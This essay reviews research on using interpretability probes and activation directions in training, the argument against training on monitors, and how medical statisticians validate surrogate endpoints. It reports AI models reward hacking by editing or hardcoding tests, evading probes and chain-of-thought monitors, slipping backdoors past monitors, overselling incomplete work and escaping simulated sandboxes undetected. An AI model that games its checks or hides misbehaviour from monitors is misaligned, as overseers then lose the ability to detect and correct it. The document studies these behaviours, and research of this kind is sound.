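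It is also unclear how well these results carry over to stronger models. Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all became mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. Detectors get more accurate as models grow, but a larger reward model could also learn which lies go undetected from fewer examples. When Cundy and Gleave gave their reward model more precise labels, they needed a more sensitive detector to produce honest models.

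They also cite a gentler use of a probe. When Papadatos and Freedman added a sycophancy probe to best-of-n selection, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) fell.

### Removing a direction during training

A developer can also use what a probe finds without rewarding the model for any probe reading. Two such methods grew out of work on emergent misalignment, a problem that Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. A developer whose training data has this effect wants the model to learn the task without also picking up the bad character.

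Concept ablation fine-tuning removes chosen directions from the activations while the model trains. For a single direction v of length 1, each list of activations h becomes

h′ = h − (v · h) v

The subtracted term is the part of h that lies along v. This makes v · h′ zero for any h, so the next layer receives no information along that direction. How strongly earlier layers write along v therefore has no effect on the loss at this point, and the gradient does not push them to change it. The model has to fit the data by some other means. The developer switches the projection off after training.

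This method doesn't reward low probe readings, so training doesn't favor ways of evading the probe. It can still fail in a related way if the model learns the same trait through other directions. Boxo and colleagues found dozens of directions that encode deception, so removing one might have little effect.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested essentially this procedure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, removing several directions at once. To find them, Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing a careful one. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations had to reflect how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf found the directions before any harmful fine-tuning, so they did not come from a model that was already misaligned.

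Ordinary fine-tuning made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned, and removing the directions throughout training reduced this to zero. A larger Qwen model graded the answers and also rated them as more coherent than before, so the drop did not come from the model writing nonsense. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Removing the chosen directions from the weight updates instead of the activations had almost none, with misalignment at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without it. These controls make it unlikely that the result is a side effect of interfering with training in general.

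However, the method had a major drawback, because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. The method therefore did not separate that behaviour from the misalignment. For a developer who wanted the model to learn the behaviour, the result would be little better than not training on the data. Nadaf used one model, and the two might be easier to separate with other data. But editing the model after training was not a substitute, since three different edits to its weights left the misalignment in place.

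### Adding a direction during training

Preventative steering does the opposite. It adds the unwanted trait to the activations during training, so that the weights need not learn it. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme introduced the method in 2025 along with persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, give the recipe. The model answers a set of questions under an "evil" system prompt and again under a helpful one. The persona vector e is the average difference between the two sets of activations at a chosen layer. During training, the activations at that layer become

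h̃ = h + α e

where α sets the strength.

Suppose training would move the model 2 units along e, because an evil character predicts the data better. If the developer adds those 2 units during training, the model already fits the data, so the weights don't need to change in that direction. When the developer removes the vector after training, the model returns to where it started. If training would not have moved the model towards evil, the added vector makes the fit worse, and the weights may move 2 units the other way to compensate. Removing the vector would then leave the model with less of the trait than it had at first.

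In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tested the method on a common task, teaching a model new facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts too recent for it to know, each phrased in 20 ways. Training a model to state unfamiliar facts could also make it more likely to make things up, and this model did hallucinate more after training. GPT-4.1-mini scored hallucination from the model's answers, so the measure did not depend on the persona vector.

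| Method | Accuracy on the new facts | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% | about 20 out of 100 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | raised |
| Preventative steering | 79% | about 20 |
| Subtracting the vector after training | 37% | about 20 |

Preventative steering lowered accuracy on the new facts by 14 points, while MMLU scores stayed steady. Subtracting the vector each time the finished model answers did far more damage. Chen and Arditi also used preventative steering with harmless medical data, where there was no trait to prevent. Hallucination and sycophancy then fell from their normal levels to about zero, which fits the idea that the weights compensate for the added vector. MMLU scores barely changed, but the experiment did not test whether the drop in sycophancy had made the model, for example, needlessly disagreeable.

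Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for harm of that kind. They fine-tuned three models on data that strongly elicits sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait to between 89% and 100%. Even at the highest strength they tried, preventative steering left hallucination at 70% or more in every model, and sycophancy between 28% and 76%. They steered at one layer and used different data from Chen and Arditi, who steered at all layers, so it is unclear why the traits were so much harder to suppress.

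With steering along the hallucination vector, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench test fell from 91% to 6% in the largest model, although hallucination fell only to 70%. The fine-tuning data had probably weakened the model's refusals, and steering undid much of that damage. With the sycophancy vector, the same model complied with 59% of unsafe requests on a second test, up from 42%, while its HarmBench result did not change and its result on a third test improved slightly. General knowledge and coherence looked normal in every case. Each figure comes from a single run with no confidence interval, so the small shifts may be noise. The HarmBench falls with the hallucination vector are less likely to be noise because they appeared in all three models.

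Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with other defences against emergent misalignment. Steering worked very well in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning, it sometimes stopped the model from learning the task at all, perhaps because a model steered towards evil writes too few good answers for training to strengthen. A KL penalty also prevented emergent misalignment, but the model then struggled to learn an arithmetic task that required unfamiliar behaviour. The best method overall mixed in ordinary examples that misaligned models predicted much less well than an aligned model did, and it used no internal direction.

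### Comparing the conditions

In all four cases, something other than the internal signal measured whether the model had improved. The cases share other features that people might credit for the result.

| | Prasad and colleagues | Cundy and Gleave | Nadaf | Chen and Arditi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the signal | Reward for each response | Labels for pairs of answers | Directions removed in training | Direction added in training |
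| Measure of the target | Gemini with web search, which also labelled the probe data | GPT-4o, checked against human labels | Larger Qwen model grading answers | GPT-4.1-mini grading answers |
| Frozen or refitted | Frozen, on a frozen copy of the model | Frozen | Fixed before training | Fixed before training |
| Gradient through a score | No | No | No score in the loss | No score in the loss |
| KL penalty | Weight 0.02, reference replaced once | Weight 0.1, varied in some runs | Not part of the method | Not part of the method |
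| Easy honest solution | Withdraw the claim | Repeat what the prompt states | Keep the original character | Keep the original character |

Only a few of these conditions have experimental support. Cundy and Gleave changed the detector's sensitivity, the training algorithm and the KL penalty one at a time, so these caused the differences in honesty within their data set. Nadaf showed that the choice of directions mattered, and the steering studies varied the strength of the added vector. None of the four studies compared a frozen signal with a refitted one, compared a reward with a gradient through the probe, or tested the effect of making honesty harder.

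Freezing the signal and not backpropagating through it are probably not enough to stop a model from learning to evade it. Baker and colleagues did both when they penalized an agent's chain of thought, and the agent still learned to cheat without alerting the monitor.

The KL penalty does not distinguish the successes from the failures either. Prasad and colleagues used a weight of 0.02, which is lower than the weight at which Cundy and Gleave's models mostly lied with the weaker detector. The two weights aren't directly comparable, because the rewards were on different scales. But the penalty is very unlikely to have kept Gemma honest by holding it close to the original model, because the team replaced the reference model halfway through training.

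Two other differences look like more promising explanations. First, Baker and colleagues' monitor read the agent's reasoning, which the agent could change while still editing the tests. Goodfire's probes read the correction itself, so Gemma could not increase its reward without changing the text that the team wanted to improve. Second, Baker and colleagues' agent could get reward by cheating, and Cundy and Gleave's models got more reward for an undetected lie than for the truth. Gemma's training could reward a false claim only if the probes made a mistake.

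That would fit the comparison between the disadvantages of honesty and evasion, but these studies also differ in model, task and length of training, so the explanation remains a guess. Repeating Goodfire's run with an extra reward for confident, detailed answers could test it, because Gemma could then earn reward by keeping its false claims.

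## The argument for keeping interpretability out of training

Goodfire's experiment broke a rule that many AI safety researchers accept. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, gave the reasoning in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). Training against a detector of unaligned thoughts, he wrote, partly makes the model's thoughts more aligned and partly makes the unaligned ones harder to detect. He summarized the problem as "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In March 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a prohibition. He would let developers train on a model's output, but never on the method that produced it or on what an interpretability tool finds about that method, because developers use the tool to learn that the model is misbehaving.

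Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. The signal is imperfect, so some bad behaviour gets a good reading.
2. Training against the signal favours bad behaviour that gets a good reading.
3. Developers need the signal to check whether the model behaves badly.

So developers should not train on the signal.

People rarely reject any of these premises outright, but they disagree about how strongly training favours hidden misbehaviour and how much developers would lose if an interpretability signal stopped working.

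### Every training signal is imperfect

Hardly anyone thinks interpretability signals are perfect. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, would make an exception to the rule against training on these signals if the tools were good enough to detect every harmful thought, but considers this unlikely.

However, other training signals are imperfect too, as Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in a 2026 post that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes at length. All training rewards some stand-in for what the developers want. When a person or another model rates a model's answers, the rater misses some bad ones, so training on the ratings favours answers that only look good. Developers routinely train on such ratings anyway. Nanda sees "no fundamental reason behaviour should be fine and internals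 should be forbidden", and thinks whether to train on internals depends on facts that nobody has established yet.

The essay that quotes Nanda, published in April 2026, treats the results of ordinary training as evidence for his view. Its author thinks that today's models are helpful, honest and harmless in most contexts, and that training on imperfect ratings therefore mostly works. But it also lists exceptions, including models that oversell incomplete work and make their failures less obvious. One would expect these faults from training on ratings, because a rater who doesn't notice them will reward them.

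The alignment researcher John Wentworth also sees no difference in principle between training on outputs and training on internals, but draws the opposite conclusion. He considers training on human ratings a terrible technique because it fixes visible problems and leaves hard-to-see ones. Anyone who wants to allow training on outputs but forbid it on internals needs a reason other than imperfection.

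### How strongly training favours evasion

Yudkowsky claims that training against a detector produces some real improvement and some evasion, but he doesn't specify how much of each. His claim fits both Baker and colleagues' result, where the penalised agent cheated less and hid most of its remaining cheating, and Cundy and Gleave's, where some models became mostly honest.

Mowshowitz suggests that a cheating model gets caught at first, learns not to cheat under a little training pressure, and learns to cheat without getting caught under much more. Undetected cheating earns the most reward but is harder for the model to discover. He thinks this leaves room for some safe training, but remarkably little.

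Some experiments suggest that evasion can be much harder for models to discover than this. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert backdoors (hidden security flaws) into code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor saw only the finished code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler backdoors. When the monitor also read the reasoning, the model used it to argue that the backdoor was harmless. The model could no longer use its reasoning to get more backdoors through when it was trained against both monitors at once. This is fairly strong evidence, because the reward favoured backdoors throughout. But Sonnet 3.7 is an old model, and newer ones have more control over what their reasoning reveals.

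The same essay cites *The Obfuscation Atlas*, in which FAR.AI trained models on coding tasks where they naturally learned to write the expected test results into their programs. The researchers penalised the models using deception probes fitted on other kinds of task. Some models changed their activations so that the probe no longer fired, and others justified the cheat in their answers. With a large enough penalty and a strong enough KL term, the models became honest.

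Kaufmann and colleagues propose a rule for predicting the effects of rewarding a model's chain of thought, based on whether that reward is aligned with, unrelated to or in conflict with the reward for the final output. A penalty for planning to rig tests conflicts with a reward for passing them, because planning helps an agent rig them. A reward for readable prose would usually not conflict with the output reward. In their experiments, conflicting rewards made reasoning harder to monitor and were difficult to optimise. The rule fits what happened to Baker and colleagues' agent, and it would allow some kinds of training on reasoning that Mowshowitz forbids.

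Byrnes thinks the danger also depends on which parts of a system the reward can change. His example is human compassion. People feel distress when they merely believe that a faraway friend is suffering, so some innate reward must respond to the contents of their beliefs, much as a probe responds to activations. He argues that this reward doesn't directly push people towards beliefs it can't detect, because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. The reward directly updates only the desires, which he pictures as a linear function that scores thoughts and plans, while beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong.

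Language models have no such separation, so Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about them. He doesn't consider the human arrangement fully reliable either. He says many autistic adults find their automatic reaction to eye contact overwhelming and learn to avoid triggering it. They still know when someone is angry, but the knowledge no longer triggers the reaction.

On 13 February 2026 Byrnes added a correction that weakens the argument further. The system might already contain two deceptive plans, only one of which sets off the probe. The reward would not create the other plan, but if the system ever carried it out, the plan would escape the penalty and reinforcement would make it more common. A plan that only partly evaded the probe might also earn slightly more reward, and training could then improve on it step by step. Byrnes still considers this design much less obviously doomed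 than ordinary training on interpretability, since the reward cannot rewrite the beliefs directly.

Goodfire's hallucination experiment had something like this separation, because its reward probes read a frozen copy of Gemma. But if Gemma had produced a kind of bad correction that the probes rated highly, training would still have reinforced it.

Researchers disagree about whether rewarding a model based on a probe's output is safer than training it with gradients through the probe. Nanda is less worried about rewards, since they give the model no direct information about how to defeat the probe. One critic expects rewards to be worse, because a gradient through one probe may defeat only that probe, whereas a model that learns from reward may pick up a habit of thinking in ways that no probe detects. Nanda regards this as an open question that experiments could answer.

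### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire's broader plan, which it calls intentional design, is to control what a model learns from each piece of data (*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, February 2026). For example, a developer might want a model to learn only the arithmetic from texts in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many of these texts improves the model's arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time.

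The first step is to estimate what a text would teach. For each feature i of a sparse autoencoder, Goodfire computes

effect of the text on feature i = average over tokens of aᵢ (fᵢ · g)

where fᵢ is the feature's direction, aᵢ is how strongly the token activates it, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at that token. Features with large values are those that training on the text would affect most. In the pirate example they include arithmetic and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So".

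Acting on this information is much harder. Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because training on the data still favors pirate speech and the model finds another way to represent it. Nadaf similarly found that removing directions from the weight updates left misalignment almost unchanged. Goodfire's principle is "not fighting backprop", which means avoiding methods that oppose what the model learns from the data. It says that other algorithms can separate the arithmetic from the pirate speech, and names preventative steering and concept ablation fine-tuning among its inspirations.

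Nanda explains the principle by comparing difficulty, much as with honesty and evasion. An intervention normally only has to be harder to defeat than the wanted solution is to learn, but if the model can do well on the data only by defeating the intervention, it has to withstand every workaround that training could produce. The pirate texts look like a difficult case, because a model that doesn't talk like a pirate will predict a pirate's words badly. Emergent misalignment may be easier, since a model doesn't need a malicious character to write insecure code.

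Goodfire accepts that simply adding a probe's score to the loss would teach the model to fool the probe, but says its hallucination experiment avoided this with a fairly simple change, and that people who rule out the whole approach in advance may miss workable methods. That experiment used a reward, though, which is a different method from editing the gradient. Critics see gradient editing as another form of what Mowshowitz prohibited, because a developer who uses a tool to decide what the model may learn will block only the unwanted lessons the tool reveals, and the model will still learn the rest.

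Some critics fear that AI companies will pay Goodfire for a technique that improves their models while making them harder to check. Nanda thinks that developers of frontier models are unlikely to use model internals in training soon, because they would have to change complicated and delicate training systems. Another researcher replied that it would take at most a few days to build a system that runs a probe on finished answers and adds its score to the reward.

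### A model of the selection

Alignment researchers have also put part of the disagreement into a formula. Imagine all the models that a training recipe might produce. Each is aligned (A), deceptive in a way that a monitor detects (W), or deceptive in a way that the monitor misses (U). Suppose that training against the monitor eliminates every W and does nothing else. The remaining possibilities keep their relative probabilities, so

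P(U after training) = P(U) / (P(A) + P(U))

Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.6 for W and 0.1 for U. If training rules out W, the remaining probabilities total 0.4, so the probability of A rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and that of U rises to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Training has made an aligned model 2.5 times as likely, but it has done the same for a model whose deception nobody can detect.

Training may do more than eliminate W. It might teach honesty in general, which would favour A, or it might teach models to hide, which would favour U. Let R be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of P(A) to P(U). After training the two probabilities still add up to 1, so

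P(U after training) = P(U) / (P(U) + R · P(A))

This is no higher than the original P(U) if the denominator is at least 1. Since 1 = P(A) + P(W) + P(U), the condition is R · P(A) ≥ P(A) + P(W), or

R ≥ 1 + P(W) / P(A)

With the numbers above, the threshold is 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3. The table shows the result for several values of R.

| R | P(A) after training | P(U) after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
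| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The formula implies that the more often the monitor catches deceptive models, the stronger the case against training on it. If P(W) were 0.1 and P(A) were 0.8, an R of 1.125 would be enough. P(W) is the share of models that deceive detectably, so a developer would have to estimate it from several checkpoints trained in roughly the same way, such as failed release candidates. A thousand flagged answers from a single checkpoint do not raise P(W), and they may even help training by giving it more varied examples to generalise from.

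The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate R. A developer could try by building several monitors that fail in unrelated ways, training against some and testing with the others. Critics doubt that enough such monitors exist, and a good result would apply only to the situations the developer tested. The starting probability of U is also a guess, because the monitor, by definition, can't detect these models. If P(U) were 0.3 instead of 0.1, with P(W) still at 0.6, then P(A) would be 0.1 and the threshold would rise from 3 to 7.

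Critics also point out that the formula leaves out the loss of the monitor as a measuring device. Before training, the developer in the example could identify 60% of the possible models as deceptive. After training, the monitor gives a good reading in every row of the table, whether P(U) is 0.05 or 0.40. A company would also be tempted to report success, and people who doubted the report would have lost the most obvious way to check it.

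The threshold only determines whether undetectable deception becomes more likely. Even at R = 1, the total probability of a deceptive model falls from 0.7 to 0.25. A company might accept that exchange if it had to hand important work to a model immediately and could not tolerate a deceptive one, but it would have much less reason to if it could shelve a deceptive model after catching it. Supporters of the formula also think training on flagged examples can be reasonable for common problems that do little harm each time, such as a model doing worse work than it could.

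They reject one common reason for holding back, that developers could keep the monitor to catch deceptive models in use. If R is above the threshold, training already makes undetectable deception less likely, and the models the monitor would have caught no longer exist. A developer might still want to keep a detectably deceptive model to study it, or to convince other companies and governments that the problem is real.

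### Keeping some signals back

In a reply to Nanda reproduced in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Bronson Schoen gives the reason for treating internals differently from outputs. Developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning, which comes earlier in the causal chain. If they train on the reasoning too, they can still check the internals. But if they then train on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, they have nothing earlier to check, and the obvious suspicion is that the internals are now obfuscated too.

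Nanda answers that interpretability includes many techniques, which may not all fail together. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes might still work, as might activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. A probe for one concept might also fail while probes for other concepts keep working. This has some support, since Boxo and colleagues found dozens of directions that encode deception. But when Heo, Joo and Moon trained image classifiers to change one kind of saliency map, other kinds changed as well. It is largely unknown which tools would fail together.

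Nanda is more concerned about probes that are refitted during training than about frozen ones. After training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably fit a new one to the finished model to check it with. If the developer refits the probe every 100 steps, each refit finds whatever readable trace of the trait is left and training removes it, so eventually no probe may be able to read the model's internals. But Nanda thinks refitting would probably also change the model's behaviour more. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research drew nearly the opposite lesson from the OpenAI experiment, warning specifically about monitors that stay fixed. Mowshowitz replied that a monitor that changed during training would have essentially the same effect.

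The risk also depends on the purpose of the training. Nanda sees little danger in using internals to improve a model's coding style or its grasp of a user's language, since auditors don't rely on detecting those. Training against deception is riskier because it puts pressure on what auditors most want to detect. He places reward hacking in between, because training against it might also teach a model to hide deception in general.

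*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues for training on some signals and keeping others for checking. If the signals fail in different ways, few kinds of misbehaviour will look good on all the training signals, and those that do may still show up on a signal kept for checking. It favours training on a varied set of signals, covering activations, reasoning and outputs, and suggests that with enough variety it might even be safe to train on all of them. That last step is hard to justify, because a developer who trained on every signal would have no independent way to find out that the variety had been insufficient.

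*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some training on alignment proxies happens anyway, because almost everything in an ordinary training objective correlates somewhat with alignment. The signals a developer leaves out of training determine how well the developer can measure alignment afterwards and how much retraining costs.

Goodfire proposes dividing interpretability tools by how much compute they need. Tools used in training run at every step, so Goodfire would use sparse autoencoders and similar methods that need little compute. It would reserve activation oracles and AI agents that investigate a model at length for a thorough check before release. But many of the most successful interpretability tools share an assumption about how models represent information, and Goodfire concedes that this limits how different the two sets can be. It describes all such solutions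 as hypothetical for now and would want extensive tests before anyone used them in a frontier training run.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a stricter rule, under which a developer could train on interpretability signals only after all capabilities training was finished. It argues that a model that kept learning tasks afterward would relearn its bad habits in a sneakier form. The developer would run all safety evaluations on the version from before the interpretability training, trust the new version no more than the old one, and publish both. This keeps the signal valid for at least one version, but the developer can never use interpretability readings from the new version to show that it is safer.

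Leaving a signal out of training does not guarantee that it stays informative. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, agrees that developers should probably not train on the chain of thought, but worries that people treat this as a complete solution. A sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of the chain of thought.

### Using the signal without training on it

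A developer who finds deception has several options besides penalising it. In September 2026 Goodfire proposed using probes to stop reward hacking while it happens and to repair the tasks that encourage it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, hacked in 50–96% of their attempts at three common tests of AI agents. The team used simple synthetic code examples to find a direction in the activations that accompanies this behaviour. To check what the direction represents, they looked for the internet passages that activated it most, one of which described how chip designers can make processors that are fast only during speed tests. The probes caught hacks that a chain-of-thought monitor missed.

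Stopping a suspicious run in a deployed model puts no training pressure on the signal. During training, discarding the stopped run has the same effect as filtering, and the model still gets the full reward for any hack the probe missed.

Repairing the task removes the reward for cheating. Suppose the probe often fires on one group of coding tasks, and an engineer finds that the model can edit the test files there. Making the files read-only stops that cheat in every attempt, including those where the probe would not have fired. But loopholes that never set off the probe remain open. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Baker and colleagues say of their own work that patching only the bugs a monitor reveals might push a model towards hacks the monitor cannot detect. They had seen no evidence of this but wanted to know how much pressure a model could take before it began to hide its reasoning.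 Goodfire is still studying how much these measures would reduce reward hacking.

Once developers have identified the misbehaviour, they can also train against it less directly. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests having a language model describe the problem, both narrowly and in general, and turn the descriptions into principles. The developer would then train the misbehaving model to follow them. This teaches the model something about good behaviour that a penalty doesn't, and the author expects it to cause less obfuscation, though this is a guess.

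A developer can also use the signal to choose among finished models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) compares this with training on the signal. Suppose 90% of a company's training recipes produce misaligned models, and the company has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones would pass, and so would 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. If the company discards every model that fails and tries another recipe, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. The company would need to train five or six models on average to get one that passes.

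Now suppose the company adds the test to the loss, and models can easily learn to pass it without becoming aligned. Nearly all 1,000 models would pass, but only 100 would be aligned, so the test would not have helped the company.

MacDermott illustrates the difference with a search for a French speaker. Someone who asks people to translate a French phrase, and stops at the first who can, will probably find a French speaker. Bob instead puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 to the first person who can say a certain sentence in French. The first passer-by speaks no French, looks the sentence up with ChatGPT and takes the money.

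The selection formula gives the same comparison. Among models that would pass the test without being trained on it, aligned and undetectably misaligned models are equally common. Discarding the models that fail doesn't change that ratio, so R = 1. Training on the test changes the ratio of aligned to undetectably misaligned models from 90:90 to 100:900, so R = 1/9. Discarding is far better, but it still raises the share of undetectably misaligned models from 9% of those the company trained to 50% of those it releases.

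David Dalrymple, who posts as Davidad, made the same point in a parody of a children's story, which Mowshowitz quotes. Frog puts the chain of thought in a box that blocks all gradients, and Toad replies, "But there is still selection pressure". Selecting models with a poor test achieves little. MacDermott calculates that if 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned.

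### What developers rely on to check their models

Most monitoring of AI agents uses another language model to read what the agent does and writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, called reasoning in human language a unique opportunity for safety, although monitoring it would still miss some misbehaviour. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that this opportunity might not last. It found that existing oversight methods mostly worked, but only because current models reason in text, have interpretable internals and have limited ability to game evaluations. AISI identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse.

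Some of this had happened by December. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that, without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes at most. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

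In another test, the institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. These tests show what models can do when instructed, but not how often they would do it unprompted.

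Anthropic has responded by relying more on model internals. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the company's interpretability team had moved from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned thinking that a model never writes down and investigating incidents, where the question is often what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey says worsening chains of thought make it more urgent to monitor activations directly.

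This makes the prohibition's third premise stronger than it was when Nanda replied to Schoen. Nanda thought then that researchers had not shown internals to be useful for anything important except detecting misuse, so an obfuscated probe might have done little harm. Now one of the largest developers plans to depend on such tools for incidents and everyday monitoring. But *Loss of Oversight*, the institute's May report, described them as a promising backstop that could not yet make up for losses elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum had reached a similar view in January, and advised developers to prefer model designs that have to reason in text until interpretability can reveal as much.

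Developers' stated policies mostly concern the chain of thought. OpenAI recommended against "strong optimization pressure" on the reasoning of frontier models, which leaves room for weak pressure. The safety advocate Jeffrey Ladish, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, said that Anthropic had announced the same policy. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, both companies have said that they do not show the reasoning to the judge that rates answers for safety during training. Anthropic nevertheless accidentally exposed reasoning to the reward. OpenAI also shapes reasoning on purpose through deliberative alignment, which first trains a model to imitate written reasoning about safety rules. Schoen objects that OpenAI has not shown that this avoids obfuscation.

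Pressure can also come from customers. Mowshowitz notes that users like to read a model's reasoning, and that a company that shows it to them will want it to look presentable. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing internal reasoning, partly to avoid putting developers under this pressure.

In early 2026, Nanda attributed the convention against training on activations to neglect, saying that "no one can be bothered with the internals". Schoen doubts that neglect will keep activations out of training for long. He expects companies to adopt any method that is useful enough unless somebody has already shown that it causes obfuscation, and he thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

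## What makes a surrogate valid, for statisticians and for regulators

Drug companies also adopt markers that get their products approved sooner, so regulators have had to decide what a company must prove about a marker before relying on it. Statisticians have been trying since 1989 to define what counts as proof.

### Correlation within patients, and effects across trials

Many women with breast cancer take drugs to shrink the tumour before surgery. If the tissue the surgeon removes contains no invasive cancer, the woman has had a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes an analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, in which women with a complete response relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.51).

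In these trials, treatments that produced more complete responses were hardly better at preventing relapses and deaths. A treatment's effect on complete responses accounted for only about 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death, with a confidence interval that reached 25%. Critics objected that 12 trials were too few, compared very different treatments, and mixed several types of tumour. The true figure may well be higher, but the strong correlation among individual women is not evidence for a higher figure.

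Confounding explains part of the gap, because a woman with a less dangerous tumour tends to do better on both measures. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* puts more weight on doctors acting on the marker. Suppose 40% of women have a complete response on a new treatment and 20% on the old one. Suppose also that 10% of women with a complete response die, compared with 30% of the rest. Then 22% of women would die on the new treatment and 26% on the old. Now suppose doctors give stronger drugs after surgery to every woman without a complete response, and this cuts her risk of death from 30% to 12%. Deaths fall to 11.2% on the new treatment and 11.6% on the old, so the new treatment's advantage almost disappears, although nothing is wrong with the marker.

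Even a perfect correlation between S and T within each treatment group would not be enough to make S a valid surrogate. In the earlier equation T = 0.5S − 1.0Z, S determines T exactly within each group, but a treatment that raises S by 1 still makes patients worse off.

### Prentice's criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition in 1989. A marker is a valid surrogate for a given treatment if a test for an effect on the marker is also a valid test for an effect on the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out the conditions that Prentice used to check this:

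f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): the treatment affects the marker

f(T | Z) ≠ f(T): the treatment affects the outcome

f(T | S) ≠ f(T): the marker predicts the outcome

f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S): once the marker is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome

Here f(T | S) means the distribution of T among patients with a given value of S. The last line, which might be called the capture condition, is the most important. It means the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome shows up in the marker. The equation T = 0.5S − 1.0Z fails this condition because of the −1.0Z term.

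Buyse and Molenberghs applied the conditions to a trial of interferon-α in 190 people with age-related macular degeneration. They asked whether losing two lines on an eye chart by six months could stand in for losing three lines by one year. The drug was harmful. By one year, 47 of 87 patients on interferon had lost three lines, compared with 39 of 103 on placebo. The numbers who had lost two lines by six months were very similar, at 47 and 38. Patients who had lost two lines by six months had about 19 times the odds of losing three by one year. The drug's effect on each outcome and the association between the outcomes were all statistically significant.

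One checks the capture condition by comparing the treatment groups among patients with the same six-month reading. The table shows how many of these patients had lost three lines by one year.

| Sight at six months | Interferon | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than two lines lost | 9 of 40 (23%) | 9 of 65 (14%) |
| Two or more lines lost | 38 of 47 (81%) | 30 of 38 (79%) |

If the marker captured interferon's whole effect, the two percentages in each row would differ only by chance. Adjusted for the marker, the odds of losing three lines were 1.44 times as high on interferon, and the difference was not significant (P = 0.34). The marker therefore passes, but this is very weak evidence that it is valid. With so few patients, the trial could easily have missed a large remaining effect, and almost any marker would have passed in a trial a tenth of the size. The test can rule out a marker if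 the difference is significant, but it can't establish that a marker is valid.

A bigger trial would reduce this problem, but not others. Investigators randomise the treatment, not the marker. Suppose a drug improves the marker mainly in frail patients. Among people with the same good reading, those on the drug will be frailer than those on placebo, so comparing them mixes up the drug's effect with the effect of frailty. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* makes the general point that holding the marker fixed in an analysis is not the same as holding it fixed in an experiment.

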